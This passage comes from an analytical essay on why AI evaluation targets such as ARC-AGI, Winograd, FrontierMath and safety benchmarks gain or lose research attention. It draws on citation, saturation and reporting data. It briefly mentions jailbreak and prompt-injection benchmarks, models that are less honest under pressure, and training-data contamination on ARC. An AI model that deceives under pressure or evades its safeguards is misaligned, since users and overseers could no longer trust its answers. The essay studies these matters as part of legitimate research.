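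The findings of Richardson and colleagues are a reason to check what researchers measured as well as what they chose to write about. A team might test many properties and discuss only the familiar ones in its abstract. Someone who counted abstracts would then conclude that nobody had measured the others.

The comparison between importance and attention doesn't carry over to evaluation targets. Broken copies of an essential gene are rare in the population whether or not anyone has studied it, but there is no similar measure of how much honesty under pressure matters. Hendrycks and Mazeika's ratings are the judgement of two people who work in the field. Records of past harm would be a poor substitute, because people are more likely to notice failures they already look for, and some of the worst possible harms haven't happened. There is also no complete list of evaluation targets. A target's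 importance can change within a year as models gain new abilities, while a gene's role in the body stays much the same.

Researchers therefore can't calculate the same ratio for evaluation targets that Stoeger and colleagues calculated for genes. If there are one tenth as many papers on honesty under pressure as on bug fixing, the gap could reflect neglect or a sound judgement about where effort is most useful.

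## Records of which AI benchmarks get used

Researchers leave detailed records of which benchmarks they use, though nobody can measure the importance of an evaluation target the way biologists can measure a gene's. The largest collection of these records used to be Papers With Code, a website where anyone could enter a paper's results. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues used its data for 2015 to 2020 to study 133 areas of machine learning, such as face recognition.

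Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if the papers in an area use all its datasets equally often, and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median area had a coefficient of 0.60. An area with five datasets would have that coefficient if they accounted for 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 per cent of uses. After adjusting for each area's size and age, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 in five years, though by less in language processing. Across the whole website, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

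A shortage of new datasets doesn't explain this. In the median area, 62.5 per cent of the datasets in use were made specifically for that area, but about 58 per cent of papers used datasets borrowed from elsewhere. In image generation, only 7.5 per cent of papers used a dataset designed for that purpose.

Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration is healthy. Researchers need to work on the same benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and only a few institutions can afford to build very large datasets or have access to material such as medical records. A high coefficient alone is therefore not evidence of neglect.

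Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used the same website to examine 3,765 benchmarks for language and vision. Nearly half (49 per cent) had results from fewer than three points in time. Many benchmarks evidently fail to catch on, but the website is missing results, which makes the number look higher than it is. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers that cited 20 randomly chosen datasets, and estimated that the website held about a third of the results that had set a new record. Only 14 of the 365 papers contained such a result, so the true share held by the website could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 54 per cent. If the website captured one result in three at random, a benchmark with six published results would have about a two-in-three chance of showing fewer than three.

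### Benchmarks with slow starts

If early failure drives researchers away, few benchmarks should recover from a slow start. Ott and colleagues grouped 1,079 best-score histories from 654 benchmarks by shape. In 460 of them the best score rose steadily, in 378 it rose early and then levelled off, and in 241 it stayed nearly flat before a late jump.

More than a fifth of these histories started slowly and then jumped, so researchers don't always abandon a benchmark when early progress stalls. But Ott and colleagues included only histories with at least five entries over at least a year, which excludes any benchmark that researchers gave up on after one or two disappointing results. They also rescaled every history to run from 0 to 1, so a start that looks flat next to a large later jump may still have included gains big enough to publish.

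### What popular benchmarks have in common

Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones to find out why some benchmarks catch on. All 40 had their first recorded results in 2018.

| Feature | Popular | Unpopular |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with results (median) | 14 | 2 |
| Kinds of task the dataset served (median) | 2 | 1 |
| Separate tests within the dataset (median) | 2 | 1 |
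| Had its own leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| First or last author at a leading company or university | 50% | 20% |
| Began as part of a competition | 10% | 15% |

All the differences except the one for competitions were statistically significant. But Ott and colleagues tested seven features on only 40 datasets, so some of the weaker results, such as the one for leading institutions, could be due to chance. The figures for competitions compare two datasets with three, which is too few to show whether competitions help. Popularity may also have caused some of the differences, since researchers are more likely to find a second use for a well-known dataset.

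The seven features did not include difficulty. We can't tell from this comparison whether the unpopular datasets were harder or whether the first papers to use them made any progress.

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied AI safety benchmarks in more detail in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*. They searched for every benchmark paper published between November 2022 and November 2024 on three problems with language models, and found 31. Thirteen were about hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, and twelve were about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The other six were about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes.

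No central register records who runs a safety benchmark, so Chu and colleagues mainly used citations per day, excluding self-citations, as a proxy for adoption. This proxy is rough because a much-cited benchmark may have few users. Ott and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the papers citing a dataset reported results on it.

Benchmarks tended to get more citations per day when their most prominent author had a higher h-index (rank correlation 0.71). The h-index measures how many well-cited papers a researcher has. Famous authors may attract attention whatever they publish, or they may make better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations. An experiment like those of van de Rijt and colleagues isn't possible here, because nobody assigns authors to benchmarks at random.

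Chu and colleagues also tested whether the benchmarks' code worked. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the examples that came with each benchmark, allowing up to four hours for setup and repairs. The code ran without changes for 39 per cent of the benchmarks and after changes for another 29 per cent. The rest had no public code or had code that the researchers could not run.

Benchmarks whose code ran unmodified had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code. Benchmarks whose code needed repairs did not, but the direct comparison between unmodified and repaired code was inconclusive. The evidence that working code helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that convenience does. Code quality, measured by automatic checks of style and maintainability, had no significant relationship with citations.

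This is roughly what we would expect if benchmarks with shared code work like the standardised packages Fujimura described in cancer research. A student testing an idea needs the scoring program to run but has little reason to care whether it is well written.

Bad code can also hide progress. When OpenAI changed a software library that many of the benchmarks relied on, the two researchers repaired the affected code in different ways. Two research teams that did the same could end up running slightly different tests under the same name. On a hard benchmark, where real gains may be small, the resulting differences in score could be just as large.

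Chu and colleagues examined eleven possible influences on adoption besides code, including the authors' institutions and whether the paper had been formally published. They did not examine the benchmark's difficulty or how much progress the first papers to use it made. Prominent authors might choose targets on which progress is easier, in which case difficulty would affect adoption without appearing in the results. All three topics in the study were already popular, so it has little bearing on targets that few people work on.

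Chu and colleagues compared the 31 benchmark papers with 382 other papers on the same three topics and found no significant difference in citations. Introducing a safety benchmark thus seems to be rewarded about as well as other safety research, at least among the well-known papers they studied. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of safety benchmarks which found that about 46 per cent of them dated from 2023, and that another 15 appeared in the first two months of 2024. This fits what the model by Bergstrom and colleagues leads us to expect, which is that researchers will produce many new tests if the first paper on a test brings a good reward. To confirm the other half of that expectation, we would need to know how many people then tried to improve the scores.

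### Luck and reviewers' expectations

A benchmark's popularity may depend partly on who happens to use it first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test of whether language models match verbs to their subjects. The test became more popular after researchers used it to show that recurrent networks, an older design, had an advantage over the newer Transformer. Dehghani and colleagues compare early interest in a benchmark to a social media post going viral, which amounts to preferential attachment. They support this with examples, not with data on many benchmarks.

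Dehghani and colleagues measured how much the choice of tests affects which methods look best. They took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding, and compared the models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tests. Six different models came first in at least one combination, and the combinations produced almost 60 different top-three rankings. A researcher whose method would do well on a neglected target may therefore get no credit for it because the accepted tests measure something else.

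Dehghani and colleagues write that researchers learn to choose safe benchmarks because reviewers object when a familiar one is missing. They looked at papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them reported results on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. They didn't check how many rarely cited papers also used GLUE, so this doesn't prove that leaving it out would have hurt a paper.

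If reviewers insist on familiar tests, someone working on a hard, unfamiliar target has to do well on the popular benchmarks too. Dehghani and colleagues worry that new approaches will struggle at first against carefully tuned, established models. This concern about early visible progress applies to new methods on popular benchmarks. When they discuss why benchmarks themselves fade, they mention crowded subject areas and inconvenient scoring, not low early scores.

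### How to tell a mastered test from a stuck one

Developers of AI models also decide which benchmarks get used. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 developers' documents and kept 60 in their final sample. They removed some for reasons other than rarity, such as the benchmark's use of images, so the drop suggests that relatively few benchmarks recur but doesn't show how few.

For each of the 60, they calculated a saturation index from the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅. They first estimate how large a gap between the two could arise from noise alone. For a test with n questions and scores written as fractions, the formula is

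noise = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n ).

Akhtar and colleagues then divide the actual gap by the noise to get R, and define the index as e^(−R²). The index falls from 1 toward 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. They call an index of at least 0.7 high saturation and at least 0.9 very high.

Math-500, for example, has 500 mathematics problems. The best model in the data scored 99.2 per cent and the fifth-best 98.2, a gap of 1 percentage point. The formula puts the noise at about 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. The top five models are hard to tell apart and have almost no room to improve on this benchmark.

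On LiveBench, a regularly updated test with 1,000 questions, the top five models were within 1.1 points of each other, and the noise was about 10 points. Its index is 0.99, higher than for Math-500, but the models scored only around 79 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, since better models could still gain about 20 points.

The index alone can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one they almost entirely fail, which matters for hard targets. If a test has 100 tasks, and the best model solves one and the fifth-best solves none, its index would be 0.90. Anyone who looked only at that number might think that models had mastered the test.

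Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation by this measure. That count depends heavily on the noise formula, which divides by the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, as the usual formula does. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that test size would not affect the index too strongly. With the usual formula, the index for Math-500 would fall from 0.92 to 0.14, which they would classify as low.

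How often a benchmark appeared in developers' technical reports was almost uncorrelated with its index (0.05). Among well-established benchmarks, developers don't seem to favour those that still separate the top models. But the index describes the latest scores, so to test whether early progress attracts users, Akhtar and colleagues would have needed to know how much scores rose soon after each benchmark was released.

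A lack of progress can also result from a flawed test. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software bugs, had checks that rejected correct solutions. Researchers who abandon a test for that reason are not neglecting what it was meant to measure.

### Which results developers publish

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has one table for nine benchmarks of general ability and another for nine of safety and responsible AI. Both cover the same seven models, all released in 2025. The numbers below show how many of the nine results in each table the developers had reported.

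| Model | General ability | Safety and responsible AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of 63 possible results on general ability and 5 of 63 on safety and responsible AI. Stanford HAI had found a similar gap in its 2024 and 2025 reports.

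Difficulty doesn't explain the gap well. The benchmarks of general ability include FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers set out to write extremely hard questions. Akhtar and colleagues gave Humanity's Last Exam a saturation index of only 0.22, because the top five models were spread over 11 points. Developers are evidently willing to publish low scores on a hard test if it can still distinguish better models from worse ones.

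Measurement problems explain only part of the gap. Stanford HAI notes that fairness depends on the setting, but considers resistance to jailbreaks easier to measure in the same way for every model. Yet only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. Weak incentives to publish would explain this better and would fit what developers' employees told Reuel and colleagues in interviews.

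Stanford HAI cautions that a cell may also be blank because the developer ran the test internally and didn't publish the result. The StrongREJECT cell would also be blank for a developer that only published results on a different jailbreak test. Still, the table shows that outsiders can't use these benchmarks to compare most of the models or follow progress.

Stanford HAI finds that the main public outside testers also concentrate on reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images, so they do little to fill the gaps. Factual accuracy is an exception. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ran 26 of them on 6,000 questions and found hallucination rates between 22 and 94 per cent. As with MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, many models did very badly, but few were close to the floor, so the scores could still be used to rank them.

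### The missing failures

To find out whether early failure drives researchers away, we would need to compare benchmarks that showed early progress with similar ones that didn't. Most of these records leave out too many of the failures. Koch and colleagues excluded datasets used only by their makers. Akhtar and colleagues studied mostly well-established benchmarks, and Chu and colleagues could include only benchmarks that someone had finished and written up.

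A record of only the benchmarks still in use isn't enough to tell whether early gains help keep a benchmark alive. Suppose, for example, that 65 benchmarks are still in use after five years, and 60 of them showed a clear gain in their first year. If researchers originally launched 100 benchmarks that showed an early gain and 100 that didn't, then 60 per cent of the first group survived and only 5 per cent of the second, which is strong evidence that early gains help. But if they launched 600 with an early gain and 50 without, then 10 per cent of each group survived and the early gain made no difference.

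The data that Ott and colleagues collected come closest to what is needed to test whether early failure leads researchers to neglect a benchmark, because they include many benchmarks with only one or two recorded results. Someone could take benchmarks from the same year and subject, measure how far the best score on each rose in the first year, and count how many papers used each one later. Gaps in Papers With Code would still be a problem, because a missing early result could make a successful start look like a failure. Neither Ott and colleagues nor the other studies attempted this comparison. Their records are good evidence that researchers concentrate on a few benchmarks, but only weak evidence about whether early failure is the reason.

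Even a complete list of benchmarks would leave out targets that have no benchmark. To find those, researchers have to start from what people need. In earlier work on medicine, Ott and colleagues compared the tasks that clinicians said they wanted AI to take over with existing benchmarks. They found no benchmarks for some of the most urgently wanted tasks, such as documentation and administrative work.

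## Histories of AI benchmarks that began with scores near zero

The best systems initially scored near zero or chance on ARC-AGI, the Winograd Schema Challenge, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on ARC-AGI and the Winograd Schema Challenge then rose slowly for years, while scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam jumped within weeks.

### ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, François Chollet, a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it already has. To measure this, he released 1,000 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

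*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried ARC's hidden test puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, scored zero on a public set. In the first ARC contest, held on Kaggle that year, no entry based on deep learning scored above 1 per cent. The winning program scored 20 per cent by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations.

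The table covers the contests from that point on. Most of its figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and the history on the ARC Prize website. The number of teams and the scores for 2026 come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Year | Prize money | Teams | Best contest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20,000 | 913 | 20% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| 2022 | $100,000 | 118 | – |
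| 2023 | $100,000 | over 265 | 30% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| 2024 | over $1 million | 1,430 | 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| 2025 | $1 million | 1,455 | 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| 2026 | $2 million | 8,466 | 91% on ARC-AGI-2, 73% on ARC-AGI-3 |

The 2022 contest offered five times as much money as the 2020 contest but attracted about an eighth as many teams. The poor scores in 2020 may have discouraged people from entering, which would be consistent with the central claim. But Lab42, a Swiss research non-profit, hosted the 2022 and 2023 contests itself, without Kaggle's large audience of regular competitors, and that could explain the drop just as well.

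In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, which included $600,000 for the first team to reach 85 per cent. Nobody won the $600,000, but the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent in five months, and researchers submitted 47 papers.

The organisers then twice replaced the test with a harder one. The first replacement, ARC-AGI-2, uses the same kind of puzzle but needs more steps of reasoning. The best score in the 2025 contest was only 24 per cent, but about as many teams entered as the year before, and the number of papers rose to 90 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

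ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions and no stated goal. People could solve all of them, while leading AI systems scored 0.26 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 2026 contests on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 together drew 708 papers and almost six times as many teams as the 2025 contest. Some of that increase may come from teams that entered both contests and from AI coding agents, which have made it easier to enter. Still, a starting score close to zero didn't keep people away from a benchmark that was already famous and well funded.

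### How much the prize achieved

The money arrived while language models were improving quickly, so the rise in 2024 could be due to either. Some of the rise didn't need better models. Chollet and Knoop's team estimate that all the 2020 entries combined would have scored 49 per cent. No single team could have built that combination, but the methods of 2020 could together solve far more puzzles than the winner did. In 2024 one contestant reached 40 per cent with the same general approach as the 2020 winner, searching through hand-written operations without a language model.

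The best entries depended on language models and used test-time training, which means training a model further on the examples in each puzzle before asking it for the answer. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman were using this method in 2023, before the ARC Prize existed. Their team, MindsAI, scored 55.5 per cent but kept its code private and so couldn't claim a prize. Other teams developed their own versions, and the official winners published one that scored 53.5 per cent.

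The prize therefore seems to have spread and improved an existing idea. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, gives it more credit, saying that it set off rapid progress after five years in which scores stayed below 20 per cent. But the best score was already 20 per cent in 2020 and at least 30 per cent in 2023, so there was slow progress before the prize.

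ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their code and run it without internet access, so AI developers couldn't win the money with their commercial models. This makes those models a useful comparison with the contest entries. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model passed 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, well above the contest winners, though it used far more computing power. In late 2025, when the best contest entry had scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a commercial model with extra software reached 54 per cent. It cost $31 per puzzle, compared with 20 cents for the contest entry.

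The order was the same in 2026. Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by 9 June, according to ARC Prize's published results. In December, the contest's organisers announced that four teams had passed 85 per cent, with a best score of 91.25 per cent.

Most of the contestants' improvement that year probably came from better open models, which anyone can download and run. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how a system built on a recent open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Systems without such models scored much lower. A small model trained from scratch reached 35.69 per cent. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a system that combined a program containing no neural network with the winning entry from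 2025 and reached 31.5 per cent.

This comparison is rough, since the teams with the best models may also have had the best ideas. Frieder attributes his scores to many design and training choices, not to any single component. But the team that won an interim prize on ARC-AGI-3 in June told ARC Prize (2026) that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images of the game. The team's hand-built tools made the results worse.

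The prize probably mattered most in 2024, when it drew people to the benchmark and made them share their methods. It may also have influenced AI developers indirectly. By the end of 2024, Chollet and colleagues had heard that several large laboratories were starting internal projects on ARC-AGI. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores alongside their new models.

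### Why nobody left ARC-AGI-3 alone

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 per cent at launch to 100 per cent less than eight months later. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 per cent on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on 24 July, GPT-6 scored 99.95 per cent on 2 September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent on 17 November.

Part of that rise came from changes to the harness, the software that passes a model each screen and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent with one that also preserved its earlier reasoning. The best score with the standard harness is now 81.2 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Faisal.

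OpenAI's reaction to its low score in July is the opposite of what the central claim predicts. Within three weeks it had looked for the cause and published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The settings let the model retain its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. In the same month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got about 99 per cent on the easier public games without changing the models (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). A company that wants customers to believe its model can reason has a strong motive to explain, and preferably fix, a bad result on a well-known reasoning test.

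### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge had much less support. It tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to when grammar doesn't settle it. In the best-known example, a city council refused some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. "They" refers to the councillors, but it would refer to the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated".

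*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test made of pairs of sentences containing an ambiguous pronoun. People find the sentences easy, but a program shouldn't be able to resolve them by counting which words occur together. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50 per cent, and a system that scores 55 is barely better than guessing.

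Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, offered $25,000 for a program that matched human performance. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2017) describes the only contest, which was held at a conference in New York in 2016 and had four contestants. They first had to answer 60 simpler pronoun questions, some with more than two options, so guessing would score about 45 per cent. The best program scored 58 per cent but needed 90 per cent to reach the second round. The organisers planned another contest for 2018 but cancelled it because too few people wanted to enter.

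The Winograd problems reappeared, in rewritten form, as one of the nine tests in GLUE, a popular language benchmark. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) left this test out of their comparison with earlier systems. They explained that it had known flaws and that every trained system so far had scored below the 65.1 per cent achievable by always giving the more common answer. This is close to the behaviour described in the central claim, although the flaws were a valid second reason for leaving the test out.

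Researchers soon returned to the Winograd problems, and nearly all the progress came from general language models. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) collected about 44,000 new problems of the same kind and trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on them. RoBERTa then scored 90.1 per cent on the original problems, about a year after BERT appeared. In 2020 GPT-3 scored between 88 and 90 per cent without any special training, although some of the problems had been in the text it learned from.

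This quick return fits sensible postponement well, but it doesn't show that anyone deliberately decided to wait. Most language researchers were working on other tests, and the models they built for those tests turned out to work on this one too.

### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

Glazer, Erdil and colleagues (2024) introduced *FrontierMath* in November 2024. It contained hundreds of unpublished problems, written by more than 60 mathematicians, with answers that a computer could check. The leading models solved fewer than 2 per cent. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2 per cent.

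Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April scored about 10 per cent in Epoch AI's own test, which was still at least five times the best score when the benchmark launched. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 40.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 on all but the hardest tier of problems.

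The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. They offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions, and almost 1,000 specialists contributed. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 3 per cent of the questions correctly, and its o1 about 9 per cent. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI reported 26.6 per cent for deep research, which could search the web. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5 per cent without web search in November 2025.

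Models have since advanced well beyond these figures, at least in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Unlike the problems in FrontierMath, whose answers mathematicians already knew, these conjectures had no known proof.

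Humanity's Last Exam tried each candidate question on leading models and generally rejected it if they answered correctly, which partly explains the low first scores. A score near zero therefore shows only that today's models fail on these particular questions, and gives little indication of how difficult the next gains will be. It is much less discouraging than the results on ARC-AGI-1 were in 2020, after 913 teams had tried and mostly failed.

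The central claim is about what happens when the first attempts bring no visible gain. On both benchmarks, the first serious attempts brought large gains within weeks, so neither is a good test of that claim. They do show that a low starting score isn't enough to deter researchers.

### What the popular benchmarks have in common

| Benchmark | Backing | Human baseline | When leading developers began to report scores |
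|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | $25,000 prize | About 92% | After several years, mostly as part of larger sets of tests |
| ARC-AGI | Prizes from $20,000 to $2 million | Two people scored 97 and 98% on ARC-AGI-1 | After five years |
| FrontierMath | OpenAI paid for problems | None at launch | Within weeks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | $500,000 for question writers | None | Within weeks |

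All four benchmarks have clear scoring, since each question has a definite answer, so scoring can't explain why some became popular and the Winograd Schema Challenge didn't. A human baseline can't explain the difference either, because the two benchmarks that attracted developers fastest had none. ARC-AGI's baseline may still have helped by showing that ordinary people could solve the puzzles and giving researchers a reason to continue despite low scores. In Kuhn's example, eighteenth-century scientists kept working on the moon's motion because they had similar independent confidence that a solution existed. But the Winograd problems offered the same assurance, and the challenge attracted four contestants in 2016.

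Money seems to help but not to be decisive. The clearest difference from the Winograd challenge is that developers could advertise their models with a high score on ARC-AGI, FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. In 2016 few companies were selling general language models, so hardly anyone had a product to promote with a good Winograd score. This agrees with what developers' employees told Reuel and colleagues. A test of honesty under pressure could have perfect scoring and a large prize and still lack this advantage, because most of its results are unflattering.

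This reading is only plausible, because there are just four cases and they differ in many ways. The Winograd contest also took place before deep learning worked well on language, and a contest with the same rules might have drawn many entrants in 2020.

### Whether waiting was the cheaper course

Neglect may have delayed progress on the slow benchmarks, or it may have saved researchers a lot of wasted effort. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the classic argument for the second view in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and each time general methods that used more computing power overtook those programs.

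A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose that special effort on a target would cost C and would solve it D years before general advances do, and that each year of having the solution is worth V. The effort is worthwhile if

V × D > C.

Spending $20 million to get a solution two years sooner is worthwhile only if the solution is worth more than $10 million a year. A program that resolves ambiguous pronouns or solves coloured puzzles is hardly worth that much in itself, and its value is mainly in what researchers learn while building it.

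Waiting seems to have been the better choice for the Winograd problems. Specialised programs still scored close to chance in 2016, and general models beat the test three years later with little extra effort. More contestants might have shortened the delay, but we have no evidence that any method available in 2016 would have worked.

ARC-AGI is different because a method for making progress did exist. A combination of entries using 2020 techniques could have reached 49 per cent, yet the best score at the end of 2023 was still only about 33 per cent. With more effort, researchers would probably have reached scores in the forties several years earlier. They are unlikely to have reached 85 per cent, since every system that did so used a much better language model than anyone had in 2020.

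Chollet and colleagues think the delay did wider harm. In their view, the field spent 2020 to early 2024 making models larger while their ability to handle new problems barely improved. They have an interest in their own benchmark being seen as important. But work on a narrow problem can contribute to the general advances that others wait for, and those contributions are lost if everybody waits. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that getting a model to reason step by step began as outside researchers' work on GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built the idea into o1.

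While researchers wait, models can also come to score well on a benchmark without gaining the property it was supposed to measure. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) accept that language models have beaten the test but argue that it was a poor measure of common sense. Something similar may have happened to ARC-AGI-2. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated the numbers in the grid into ARC's colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour or mentioned ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, whether accidentally or deliberately.

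Above all, waiting works only for targets that improve as models become more capable, as pronouns, puzzles and mathematics did. In the models that Ren and colleagues tested, honesty under pressure tended to get worse with more training, so general progress alone might never have solved the problem. Such a target may also have a much higher V than a puzzle, because people rely on the models in the meantime.

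We can't tell from these four benchmarks how often early failure leads to lasting neglect, because people remember all of them. If Lab42 had given up after 118 teams entered in 2022, and Knoop had never offered a million dollars, ARC-AGI might now be forgotten, like the many benchmarks with two or three recorded results, and we couldn't know that the methods of 2020 could have solved nearly half of it.

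## Safety evaluations: counts of papers and the histories of four targets

Some safety targets don't improve as models become more capable, so neglecting them could do lasting harm. Counts of papers give a rough idea of how much attention safety gets.

In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, counted about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. They made up about 2 per cent of all AI research. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A separate classification covers three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined twelve conferences.

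| Count | Papers examined | Years | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles worldwide with English titles and abstracts | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Three conferences | 55,794 | 2019–2026 | 4.2% overall, rising from 0.3% to 8.3% |
| Silva | 69,290 | 2020–2025 | 3.1% overall, rising from 0.5% to 6.4% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 | 2020–2025 | 2.8%, or 3.4% including papers that also concern ethics |

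### Why the counts differ

Most of the difference between 2 and 8.3 per cent comes from the years covered. In Silva's data, safety made up 1.5 per cent of papers in 2023, 4.0 per cent in 2024 and 6.4 per cent in 2025. ETO's data end just before that rise. Silva's figures for 2020 to 2023 give a combined share of about 0.9 per cent, less than half of ETO's. Roytburg and Miller's count covers 2025 but leaves out that year's NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences.

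Definitions explain much of the remaining difference between the counts. ETO tried to include everything commonly linked to AI safety and security. Silva counted only research on highly capable systems, such as work on misuse or loss of control, and put the robustness of narrower models in a separate class. The three-conference count does the same and also separates out truthfulness. A still wider definition can change which topic looks largest. Safe reinforcement learning, which means training agents by trial and error without dangerous mistakes, is prominent in the literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), but neither conference count has a category for it.

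Conference counts also miss what companies publish themselves. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) classified publications by title, covering 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 posts by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But the companies have different standards for what they post, so the falling share may only mean that Anthropic's product teams are publishing more.

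Safety research in general does not seem to go unrewarded. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, although a few famous papers could account for much of that difference, and the broad definition includes a lot of ordinary robustness research. Many outsiders have also joined the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

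### Which topics get the papers

Safety papers are very unevenly spread over topics. The table shows some of the largest and smallest.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (changing how a model tends to behave) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | 286 | 422 |
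| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that outperform their supervisors) | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do) | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately made to misbehave, for study) | 5 | 3 |

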